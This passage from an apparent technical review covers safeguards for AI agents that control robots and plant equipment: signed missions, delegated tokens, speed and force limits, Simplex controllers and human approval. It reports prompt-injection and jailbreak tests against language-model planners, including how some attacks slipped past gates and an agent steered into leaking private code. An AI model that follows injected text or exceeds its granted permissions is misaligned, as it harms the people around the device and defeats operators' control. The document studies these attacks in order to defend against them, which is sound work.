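Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker has almost no chance of getting an unauthorized action past the gate if their assumptions hold. If the gate accepts a mission that the operator never signed, the attacker must have forged a signature or found two different missions with the same hash. Both are practically impossible with modern cryptography. If the operator did sign the mission but the action lies outside it, the program that checks membership in Π_M(s, t) must have made an error. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that this program makes no errors, so its implementation still has to be tested.

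The researchers first wrote eleven unauthorized actions that were physically safe, along with seven legitimate ones. A safety gate alone accepted all eighteen. With the authorization gate added, the system accepted only the seven legitimate actions.

They then tried to mislead two real planners, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Alibaba's much more compliant Qwen2.5 7B, into departing from a signed mission. Half the trials used prepared text. In the other half, a second model revised the text after seeing the planner's response.

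| Planner | Misleading text | Unauthorized proposals | Rejected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prepared | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prepared | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 |

The 131 trials in which the planner didn't follow the text don't show whether the gate works. The results vary greatly by model and by type of change. Claude swapped one object for another in 17 of 20 trials, but in 40 attempts neither planner switched on a function the mission hadn't granted. An operator who had tested only the second kind of attack would have thought both planners trustworthy.

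The 109 rejections are good but preliminary evidence that the gate can work when the planner fails. The tests used symbolic actions, records such as "navigate to Station 103", without a robot or a full simulator, so they could not show whether the robot would misjudge its position or whether a command labelled "navigate" would make the motors do something else. The evidence on how the gate handles legitimate work is also limited, because it consists of seven handwritten actions.

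### Passing permission to another agent

A hospital might use one agent to schedule deliveries, another to run the robot and a third to work the lifts. The scheduling agent has to pass on some of its authority without letting the others increase it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao designed AgentCap to address this problem in software agents. It issues a short-lived token for each approved tool call. In their sample policy for a banking agent, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment.

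An agent can use its token to create a child token for another agent in the same session. The child token must name the same action and the same resource. Its number of calls and its expiry time may not exceed the parent's, and the number of further times that agents can pass it on must be strictly smaller. With *b* for calls, *e* for expiry and *d* for further delegations, and a prime marking the child, the rule is b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d. For a permission to open the door to one ward, a valid chain might look like this:

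| Holder | Door openings | Expires | Further delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent | 4 | 14:30 | 2 |
| Robot's agent | 2 | 14:20 | 1 |
| Lift agent | 1 | 14:15 | 0 |

The robot's agent cannot give the lift agent three openings, extend the time to 14:25 or change the permission to a different ward. The lift agent cannot pass its token to anyone. A gateway in front of the tools checks the entire chain of tokens on each use, so if the scheduling agent's token is no longer valid, neither are the two below it. Messages between agents grant no permissions, so a message claiming that the scheduler has approved another opening does not allow the lift agent to make one.

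These inequalities compare each child with its parent, so on their own they would not stop a parent with four openings from creating three children with four each. A system that needs a strict limit on the total must also subtract each child's share from the parent's.

AgentCap also checks where the important parts of a command come from. Even when a payment is a proper action for a banking agent, AgentCap blocks the call if the recipient appears only in a document written by a stranger. The tests used two OpenAI models and two public collections of attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which use simulated tools for tasks such as banking and email.

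| Model and test | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed to make it write misleading text, which a gate in front of the tools doesn't examine. In others, the gate enforced the policy correctly, but the attack exploited parts of a command that the policy didn't protect or sources that it didn't label.

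Tokens add little delay. Issuing a token, checking it and verifying a three-level chain each took a median of less than 0.2 milliseconds, thousands of times less than a planner takes to choose an action. A gate could check each new goal from an agent, and many commands that are sent more frequently.

### One approval, two actions

Single-use tokens don't guarantee that an agent will act only once, as Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. Suppose a user approves a transfer of $500. The agent gets a single-use token and the transfer goes through, but the confirmation message is lost, so the agent concludes that the transfer may have failed and requests permission again. If the issuer has recorded only that the first token is spent, it can issue a second token for the same approval. Another $500 then leaves the account, even though each token was used only once.

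The researchers tested how often agents make such requests by running three families of models through 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. The agents repeated the action in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, including 58% of runs where a confirmation was lost and 46% of those with a timeout. This can happen without an attacker, because retrying after an unclear result is usually sensible.

On a physical device, the second action might be another dose from a pump or another turn of a valve. AuthGuard-R offers some protection, since each mission requires a new signature and a planner cannot sign. But its operator can be either a person or a hospital's task-management service. If that service signed a new mission for every repeated request, the robot would repeat the delivery.

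Xu and colleagues' solution, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the approval itself, separate from any token. The record identifies the action, when the user confirmed it and how many times it may happen. A repeated request returns to the same record and creates no new allowance. Each permitted use moves through three stages: issued, prepared and committed. CapLease marks a use as prepared before it contacts the tool, so two copies of an agent cannot both claim it. If the tool's reply is then lost, the agent retries with the same job number, and the tool returns the earlier result without acting again. Uses of a child permission count against the parent's allowance, which also fixes the problem in the delegation example above.

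In the tests, CapLease prevented every duplicate approval and every duplicate action. An alternative that kept the same records on a central server and sent the agent only a reference to them also prevented them all, which shows that the protection comes from the records, not the form of the token. Both depend on the tool recognising a repeated job number. Without that, CapLease can limit how many times it allows an action but cannot guarantee that the physical effect happens only once. A payment service can easily look up an old transaction, but a simple pump that runs whenever it receives a signal would need a controller with a memory to detect a repeat.

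The records must also survive a breakdown. If a robot restored an old backup after a power failure, it could lose its records of missions completed since that backup and accept their tokens again. Chepuri and Srivastava's proof that tokens can't be reused assumes that this doesn't happen.

### When the gate enforces the wrong mission

This kind of gate enforces what the operator signed, even if the operator meant something else. In an early trial of AuthGuard-R, the robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low, but nobody had put that condition in the mission. The planner proposed an unnecessary return, and the gate accepted it. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. The researchers found the omission because they were looking for failures, but a hospital might not notice one until its robots started abandoning deliveries.

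An operator who tires of signing each delivery could sign one broad mission that covers every station on the floor for the whole day. The notice about Station 103 would then succeed. The signature would also make things worse in one respect, because the log would record the wrong delivery as properly authorized.

Software can find some of these mistakes before anyone uses a policy. AgentCap includes a tool that lists which permissions a policy would let an agent hold at the same time. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it checked all 28 pairs and confirmed that no agent could both access sensitive data and send it outside. It also found that contradictory rules had made one legitimate function impossible to use. A similar check on a home assistant could flag a policy that let it read messages from strangers and unlock the front door in the same session. The check couldn't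 discover that a robot should stay out when its battery is full if nobody had written that rule down.

The translation into fields is a harder problem, because it may bring a language model back into the one step that creates authority. If the pharmacist says "Station 101" and the compiler writes "Station 110", a format check will catch the error only if there is no Station 110. Otherwise the operator has to notice it on the screen before signing. Chepuri and Srivastava propose showing the mission compactly and highlighting any permission that affects privacy or physical risk. This is sensible, but security then depends partly on a busy person's attention, which has the usual weaknesses of human approval.

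Errors can also enter after signing. The normalizer might give two different commands the same standard description, or the robot might register its location as Station 101 when it is outside Station 103. In either case, a correct comparison would approve the wrong physical action. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of a single false label. With accurate labels, their system allowed no unsafe action in 9,584 test cases. It allowed 97% of unsafe actions when they marked tools that change things as read-only, and 94% when they labelled outside information as coming from the user.

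These results count against the claim that cryptography makes an agent safe, but not against using a gate. Without a gate, a new poster or email can cause a new failure at any time. A gate confines the possible errors to the mission, the labels, the translation and the robot's estimate of its own state, which people can review and test before the robot moves. Designers still have to review and test these for each device, and a gate with careless labels could give them false confidence.

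### Permissions that grow and shrink

Strict limits on an agent's access make it more secure but also stop it from completing some ordinary tasks. AgentCap reduced success on these tasks by 3 to 12 percentage points. Agents did worse under Progent, an earlier system in which the model writes a policy for each task before starting, because it often blocked legitimate values that the model hadn't anticipated. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents completed 68% of ordinary tasks under Progent and 78% under AgentCap.

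An attacker can also use a strict gate to disable the agent. AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score each time it refuses one of the agent's requests and, by default, cuts off all access after three refusals in a row. This contains an agent that an attacker is steering, but anyone who could provoke three consecutive forbidden requests could also stop a delivery robot.

Some of the loss comes from refusals that don help the agent find another way to finish the task. In tests by Xu and colleagues on 100 tasks under attack, agents safely finished 9 when the system only refused a bad action, 37 when it also returned a structured explanation, and 55 when the agent used that explanation to make a new plan. An explanation can also help an attacker by revealing which field to change next. If the gate is sound, that knowledge shouldn't get an unauthorized action through, so explaining refusals seems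 worthwhile for most devices.

Parkinson and colleagues propose letting permissions expand during a job. Under their concept, elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of access and may request more within limits its owner has set. The software that issues permissions can grant these requests without asking a person. Asking about every extension achieves little when users approve most requests, and one vendor reports that users approve 93% of a coding agent's requests. Some combinations of access are never available.

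Extra access is temporary and draws on a budget that refills over time. The charge depends on how powerful the access is and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues give reading a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. They multiply the total weight of the extra access by

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. One such combination has three parts: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. An agent with one of them pays 1.5 times the basic rate and an agent with two pays 3 times. The system refuses the third at any price. Repeated requests raise the cost further.

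In one worked example, a coding agent has to repair a failed build. It first requests read access, at 1.5 units a minute, to find the fault. It requests write access only when it is ready to make the repair, and gives up both as soon as it finishes. The job costs 93 units, and the agent has write access for 6 minutes. Requesting both kinds of access for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units. When the same agent later follows instructions in malicious text to collect private code and publish it, the rising charges limit it to eight of the owner's 48 private projects, and the ceiling prevents publication.

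The figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, so they don't show that it works. Nobody yet knows whether planners would respond to the prices or would abandon useful work to save budget. The issuing software enforces the limits however planners behave.

MCP already allows an agent's software to request further scopes partway through a task, a process called step-up authorization. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision clarifies that the software should keep the scopes it requested earlier when it requests new ones. This is convenient for long tasks, but access tends to accumulate. Parkinson and colleagues would instead withdraw each extra permission when its time ran out.

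Their ceiling would need some adjustment for a robot. A hospital robot that reads notices on walls, knows which patient gets which medicine and moves through the building has all three parts of the forbidden combination. Under a strict reading, it could never make a delivery. Parkinson and colleagues would handle such cases by having the owner approve an exception for each use, or by passing only cleaned-up information to a separate session. In the hospital, one component could read the notices and report only whether a station appeared to be closed, and a second component that never received the text could control the delivery.

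A time limit also protects less when the harm is quick. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but that someone can still leak a secret in seconds. Unlocking a door or releasing a dose is just as quick. They recommend placing irreversible actions above the ceiling or requiring approval for each use. An agent could then earn more time to navigate or inspect a room, but could not release a dose just because it had budget left.

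## Limiting what the machine can physically do

A signed mission can send a robot to the right nurse but won't slow it down if a patient steps in front of it. Machine-safety engineers dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed, by limiting the machine itself rather than its commands. Machines injure people by moving too fast, pressing too hard, reaching too far or releasing too much stored energy. Capping all four limits the injury that any command can cause, whether it comes from a pharmacist, a model making an error or a thief with the pharmacist's password.

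*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system on board, Auto GCAS, predicted that the jet would hit the ground. It rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the desert. Auto GCAS didn't need information about why the pilot had stopped flying, because it only compared the jet's projected path with the terrain.

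In run time assurance, a mechanism between the main controller and the machine passes safe commands through and changes unsafe ones. Its guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof when an operator changes language models. The same is true of an authorization gate. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and present the mechanism as an additional safeguard.

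### Limits in the hardware and around it

Some limits need no software. A weak motor can't push hard, and a hospital robot with a short arm can't reach the next bed. A steel stop keeps a joint from turning too far, even if an attacker has taken over every computer in the building.

ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots, has a category called Class I for robots that are limited by design. Whether a robot qualifies depends on the most its arm could do without the limits set by its safety functions. The criteria include an arm mass of 10 kilograms or less and a top speed of 250 millimetres per second or less. ANSI, the US standards body, lists a method for testing a Class I robot's maximum force among the changes in the 2025 edition.

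The energy of a moving object is ½mv², so halving its speed reduces the energy more than halving its mass does. A 10-kilogram arm moving as a whole at 0.25 metres per second carries about 0.3 joules, roughly what a one-kilogram bag gains by falling 3 centimetres. At 1 metre per second it carries 5 joules, 16 times as much. Force needs its own limit, because an arm that traps a hand against a table can keep squeezing after it stops moving.

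Many jobs need a stronger or faster robot than this, so engineers control where it may move and who can be near it. Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that laser scanners or light curtains can detect a person approaching, and the robot's own safety functions can sometimes provide the protection, so a safeguarded robot cell doesn't need a fence. Nelson Shea works for the robot maker Universal Robots and chaired the ISO group responsible for these standards.

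Protected zones work well where people and machines can mostly stay apart. In a hospital corridor they share the floor all day, so the right speed limit depends on how far away the nearest person is. A fixed cap such as ROSClaw's 1 metre per second may suit an empty corridor, but it is too high when the machine is half a metre from someone's legs.

### How much clear floor a robot needs

A literature review by Or (2026), *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, includes a calculation for a warehouse robot on its way to a pallet. The distance the robot needs in order to stop is

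d_stop = vτ + v² / (2a) + d_margin

The first term is how far the robot travels at speed v during the delay τ, before its brakes act. The next is how far it travels while braking at deceleration a, and the last is a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs

0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres

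If a stack of boxes hides part of the aisle and only 0.8 metres is reliably clear, the safety gate must refuse the command or slow the robot. Slowing it is usually better. By the same equation, the robot can stop within 0.8 metres at about 1.04 metres per second, a reduction of only 13%.

Changing one value at a time shows what matters most.

| Condition | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Original values | 0.95 m |
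| Braking half as strong, for example on a wet floor | 1.40 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 1.85 m |
| Speed of 2.4 m/s | 2.60 m |
| Delay of 3 seconds | 4.25 m |

A language-model planner can take 1 to 3 seconds to respond, so a robot that relied on its planner to notice an obstacle would need up to 4.25 metres of clear floor to stop. The faster local program that decides when to brake needs a realistic estimate of how quickly the robot can slow down, since a heavy load can reduce braking as much as a wet floor can.

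The calculation also shows why a machine can be unsafe before it hits anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't crashed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent it. Engineers therefore define the safe set more narrowly, as the combinations of position and speed from which the machine can still avoid harm. A safety gate has to keep the robot inside that set, so it must act while there is still room to stop.

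### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture limits what a machine can physically do by switching between two controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the job and may be as complex as its designers like, since nobody has to prove it safe. A high-assurance controller may do the job badly or not at all, but its designers have shown that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module chooses which of the two controls the machine. The idea predates language models. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier.

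In a delivery robot, the high-performance controller could include the language model and the navigation software, while the high-assurance controller might only brake in a straight line and hold the robot still. On each cycle, the decision module works out where the proposed command would leave the robot. If the high-assurance controller could still stop the robot safely from there, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, the high-assurance controller takes over.

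The decision module has to switch before the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, because the robot keeps moving between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution of shrinking the set by the most that the machine's state could change in one cycle. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second with a 20-millisecond cycle covers 2.4 centimetres between checks, so the module has to switch at least that far from the edge.

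Designers must also decide when to hand control back to the main controller. If the module does so as soon as the robot is safe, the main controller may immediately repeat its mistake, and the robot can jerk between driving and braking. Hobbs and colleagues note that this chatter can wear out actuators. A latched switch instead leaves the safe controller in charge until a further condition is met, such as a person having looked at the problem. Latching seems better for an agent that keeps proposing dangerous commands, since the cause may be an attack that won't stop on its own.

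Simplex greatly reduces the amount of software that has to be correct, but *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that its guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module both run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three run on one computer, a crash or an intruder could disable the safety controller along with the complex controller it is supposed to back up.

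Not every machine has a simple backup. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall on someone. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets designers use a backup controller nobody has proved safe in advance, by checking that controller's commands while the machine runs. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the runtime checks provably prevented collisions.

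### Replacing a command with the nearest permitted one

Simplex discards the main controller's command completely when it switches. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible. If A_safe is the set of all commands that satisfy the limits at this moment, the filter sends

ã = the member of A_safe closest to a

where *a* is the proposed command. A command that is already safe is its own closest match, so it passes unchanged. In the warehouse example, the filter would replace 1.2 metres per second with 1.04. If the agent steered the robot diagonally into a wall, the filter could remove the part of the motion towards the wall and keep the part along it. The robot would still make progress where a simple switch would have stopped it.

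The filter needs a way to tell which commands are safe, and a control barrier function is one of the main tools for this. It is a number, h, that engineers calculate from the machine's current state. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and rises as h rises. The machine may use its safety reserve, but the maximum rate at which it may do so falls as the reserve shrinks, and reaches zero when the reserve is gone.

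Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall, and its designers want it to stay behind a line on the floor. Let h be the distance to the line in metres. Driving forward at speed v reduces that distance by v metres each second, so ḣ = −v. If the designers choose α(h) = kh, the condition becomes

−v + kh ≥ 0, or v ≤ kh

With k equal to 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre from the line, 0.5 when it is half a metre away and 0.1 at 10 centimetres. It approaches the line but never crosses it. If the agent requests 1.2 metres per second at half a metre, the filter sends 0.5. A command to reverse makes v negative, so the filter passes it unchanged.

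A larger k lets the robot keep its speed for longer, but it then has to brake harder. A robot that follows this limit exactly has to decelerate at k times its speed. The warehouse robot's brakes provide at most 1.6 metres per second squared. At 1.2 metres per second, k = 1 requires 1.2 metres per second squared, which is within that limit, but k = 3 requires 3.6. With k = 3, the filter would also start to slow the robot only 0.4 metres from the line. The robot needs 0.45 metres to stop, so it would cross the line even though the equation appears to rule this out.

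Engineers can prevent this by making h account for braking. For an object approaching an obstacle at distance d, Hobbs and colleagues use a function equivalent to h = 2ad − v², which reaches zero when the object has just enough room to stop. With the warehouse robot's values, this happens 0.45 metres from the obstacle, which is the braking distance in the earlier sum.

A few lines of algebra give the safe set for a robot moving in a straight line. The set is much harder to find for a humanoid with dozens of joints, and the usual methods produce one smaller than the true set, so the robot slows down or stops when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same problem in fast Simplex checks based on barrier functions. These checks take little computing time, but their quality depends on the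 barrier function, and a restrictive function makes them too conservative.

### When the robot's picture of the world is wrong

All these calculations use the robot's estimate of where things are. A review by Or describes how a robot can collide with something even when every program works as intended. Someone leaves a pallet in an aisle after the robot has last updated its map. The planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle, and a check on the wording of the instruction finds nothing malicious in "move to the target pallet". The motor controller relies on the map and accepts the speed. The robot drives into the pallet without any program crashing or raising an alarm.

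The review calls it a silent failure when the system authorizes an action that is impermissible given the true state of the world, or that the evidence was too weak to justify. Under the second condition, a robot that drives blindly down an aisle has failed even if the aisle happens to be empty. Counting such cases is sensible because an operator who recorded only collisions would not learn about the weakness until someone was injured.

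One safeguard is to check a command against every state that is plausible given the sensor readings, instead of only the most likely one. Let U be the set of plausible states. Each limit k has a number c_k(a, s), which is zero or less when action *a* respects that limit in state *s*. The gate calculates the worst case,

q(a) = the largest c_k(a, s) over all limits k and all states s in U

and allows the action only if q(a) ≤ 0. For the warehouse robot, c can be the stopping distance minus the clear distance. Suppose a sensor measures 1.1 metres of clear floor but could be wrong by 0.3 metres either way.

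| Possible clear distance | c at 1.2 m/s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | −0.45 | Allowed |
| 1.1 m (most likely) | −0.15 | Allowed |
| 0.8 m | +0.15 | **Refused** |

A gate that used only the most likely distance would accept the command, but the worst-case gate rejects it, and the robot has to slow down until it gets a better reading. In the RoboSpoof tests, blurred images made language models much more likely to attempt dangerous tasks. Blur makes a worst-case gate stricter, because it widens the range of plausible states and leaves fewer permitted actions.

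The method still fails if the true state lies outside U. If the software treats the old map as roughly right, U may allow for shelves being a few centimetres out of place but not for a new pallet. The gate must therefore also check how old its information is and whether its sensors are working. Hobbs and colleagues describe two simple checks: components send regular "heartbeat" signals so that other components can detect when one fails, and software rejects readings outside a reasonable range.

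The right response to a detected fault depends on the machine. Auto GCAS doesn't start a recovery if one of its supporting systems has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. Not intervening is safe because there is normally a pilot to fly the aircraft. A delivery robot with nobody on board should usually stop.

Cryptography doesn't solve this problem, because a signature on a sensor message proves who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its contents were true. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) showed on a real robot arm that properly authenticated messages can misrepresent what the arm is doing. The same can happen without an attacker, for example when someone bumps a laser scanner out of alignment and it keeps sending authentic but wrong distances. An independent sensor on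 the wall or in the floor would give the safety gate something to compare those distances with.

### Turning general rules into checks on a scene

A filter can enforce a distance because it is a number, but many reasonable rules, such as "do not block an emergency exit" or "respect people's privacy", are not numerical. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which translates such rules into checks that a conventional program can perform.

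Before the robot starts work, its designer writes the general rules and a description of what the robot can do. While it runs, the robot builds a map that lists regions, the paths between them and the objects or people in each. A language model separate from the planner reads the map and applies each rule to it, reasoning step by step. If the rule is to avoid hazardous areas and the map shows a building site in region 3, the model might write "never go to region 3". It writes in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. RoboGuard joins the results into one specification:

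φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan must satisfy the statements for all n rules. A conventional program then checks the planner's proposed actions one by one. If the whole plan satisfies φ_safe, the robot carries it out. If not, the program substitutes behaviour that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output satisfies φ_safe whatever the planner proposes. The user's request never reaches the model that writes the specification, so a malicious user can't use it to make that model drop a rule.

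The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. They worded each request in ten ways and tried each wording in three types of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. Both the planner and RoboGuard used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| Type of request | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
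|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed attack text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated attack with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, the automated attack succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it, and all ten safe tasks still worked. The test is encouraging but small, since zero successes in 35 independent trials would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 8%.

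In the simulations, harmful plans got through because the language model had written the wrong specification, not because the program had failed to enforce it. In some scenes, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. In the office-building tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 12.8% without it. Making the model's output more random raised the rate without reasoning to 25.7%.

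RoboGuard's proof therefore covers only what happens after the language model has finished. The model and the map it reads are both part of the trusted base. In one physical trial, a malicious request told the robot to find and hit a person. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a rule against the collision. If a person had stepped out from behind a door a metre away, that rule might have come too late, since each update requires a call to a language model. Ravichandran and colleagues also say that temporal logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on how the robot moves. A robot could use RoboGuard to check its plan and a much faster filter to check its speed.

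### Safe movements that still do harm

Limits on motion don't prevent harm that has other causes, such as a patient taking the wrong medicine. A robot can film a private room without moving. It can also block an emergency exit by standing still, which is what a simple safety controller makes it do when something goes wrong.

RoboGuard can address more kinds of harm than a speed limit can, because its rules can cover privacy and exits. It still couldn't detect a delivery of the wrong medicine unless its rules and map recorded who each package was for, and a signed mission is a better place for that information. Designers can remove some of these harms by leaving out hardware. A delivery robot that navigates by laser scanner and has no camera cannot film anyone. But leaving out a part also stops the robot from doing some useful work, such as reading a notice that a nurse's station has closed.

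Tight physical limits have a similar drawback. A robot takes 400 seconds to travel a 100-metre corridor at 0.25 metres per second, compared with 83 seconds at 1.2 metres per second. An arm too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to open a fire door. Mitsubishi Electric suggests Class I robots for handling test tubes, sorting light products and assembling small electronics, and warns about their limited strength and speed. The limits matter little for those jobs, and a hospital laboratory would be wise to accept them.

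People may also switch off an overcautious mechanism. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would be enough. The system's designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a crash. Pilots can choose smaller safety buffers for low flying or turn the system off.

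The off switch helped pilots trust the system, and hospital staff may want one for the same reason. An agent shouldn't have access to the off switch or any other safety setting. If a planner could raise a speed limit, widen a permitted zone or disable a sensor, an attacker who controlled the planner could too.

### What robot safety standards require

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots, and ISO (2025) published the current edition of its second part in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool on the arm, the object it handles and the space around it. The 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Nelson Shea, who expected ISO to withdraw the older edition in spring 2027.

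iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* lists requirements that correspond closely to the limits in this section: speed limits, restricted spaces, minimum separation distances, emergency and protective stops, and monitored standstill, in which the control system checks that a stationary robot stays still. The new edition incorporates an earlier specification on robots that work alongside people. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, this includes limits on the force and pressure that a robot may exert on a person in a collision. The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements.

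The standard leaves out many of the devices that an agent might control. Part 2 doesn't apply to healthcare, prosthetics, consumer products or service robots in places open to the public, so it would cover an arm packing medicines in a factory but not the robot delivering them on a ward. When an industrial arm is mounted on a mobile base, Part 2 doesn't cover the hazards of the base driving.

ISO 13482 covers service robots. Its 2014 edition is due for replacement, and ISO lists the new edition as a final draft in the approval phase. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, by the testing company Intertek, already calls it "EN ISO 13482:2026", but that doesn't establish that ISO has published it. An earlier draft, ISO (2024), has sections on speed, force, stopping, limits to a robot's operating space, autonomous decisions and unauthorized use. It also covers wearable robots and defines a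 low-power one as a robot that its user can overpower, so the limit depends on the wearer's strength.

That draft mainly addresses human safety and excludes medical devices, so the force limits for a prosthesis or a medical exoskeleton have to come from other rules.

Following such a standard is often voluntary. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the Slovak standards office's copy of Part 2, describes it as one voluntary means of meeting the essential requirements of EU machinery law. ISO is working on requirements common to industrial and service robots, but they were still a working draft in April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 25874.2*. For now, a company that uses one agent to control a factory arm and a delivery robot therefore has to work from two standards.

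## Keeping a person's approval before movement

A pump at a waterworks can run well below its maximum rate and still add chlorine to water that has already been dosed. No set of rules covers every case like this, so operators of plants and critical infrastructure have good reason to want a person to approve each movement before an agent makes it.

The strongest argument for requiring a person's approval before movement is that some physical mistakes can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup. For example, a waterworks can't recall water that has reached people's homes. An operator may also have information the agent lacks, such as a radio message that a maintenance crew has entered a tank.

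Approval also matters because someone must be accountable for the result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that when several agents share a job, it becomes hard to tell which decision caused an error and who was responsible. If a named operator approved the action, investigators at least know whom to ask and what that person saw.

### Four ways to involve a person

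People often call all of these arrangements "human in the loop", but they give a person very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | At the waterworks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only advises | The agent suggests a lower dose, and the operator sets the pump | The operator may copy the advice without checking it |
| A person approves each action | The operator accepts or rejects each change before it reaches the pump | Frequent requests use up time and attention |
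| A person approves a plan | The operator accepts a dosing schedule for the day | Conditions may change after the approval |
| A person watches and can intervene | The agent adjusts the pump while the operator watches the readings | Harm may occur before the operator reacts |

In the last arrangement, the pump moves unless somebody objects, so it can move without a person's approval. Having a person approve the plan first avoids this, and a signed mission is one way to record that approval.

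An approval step can also let a person change the proposed action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. A user can confirm a proposed action, or the agent can hand control back so that the user can change the values or add information first. The second option suits a pump operator who agrees that the dose should fall, but by less than the agent proposed.

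### Guidance for plants and infrastructure

Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical things. It includes industrial controls, building management systems, fire controls and door locks, so hospitals and power stations both have it. The main guidance on using AI with operational technology is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the US. BP and several security companies contributed to the guidance, which is voluntary.

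The agencies hold people responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. They consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions in these settings, because a model can invent a plausible but false answer. They also advise operators to limit active AI control without a person in the loop, but don't forbid it. If a system only makes recommendations, staff can review these through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. If it changes the control logic itself, a problem can grow before anyone notices. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person should step in.

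Plants also separate their networks so that an intruder on the office network can't easily reach the machinery. In IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, equipment with similar security needs is grouped into zones, and the connections between zones are called conduits. A waterworks might put its pumps and their controllers in one zone and its office computers in another. The conduit between them could carry readings out to the office but no commands back.

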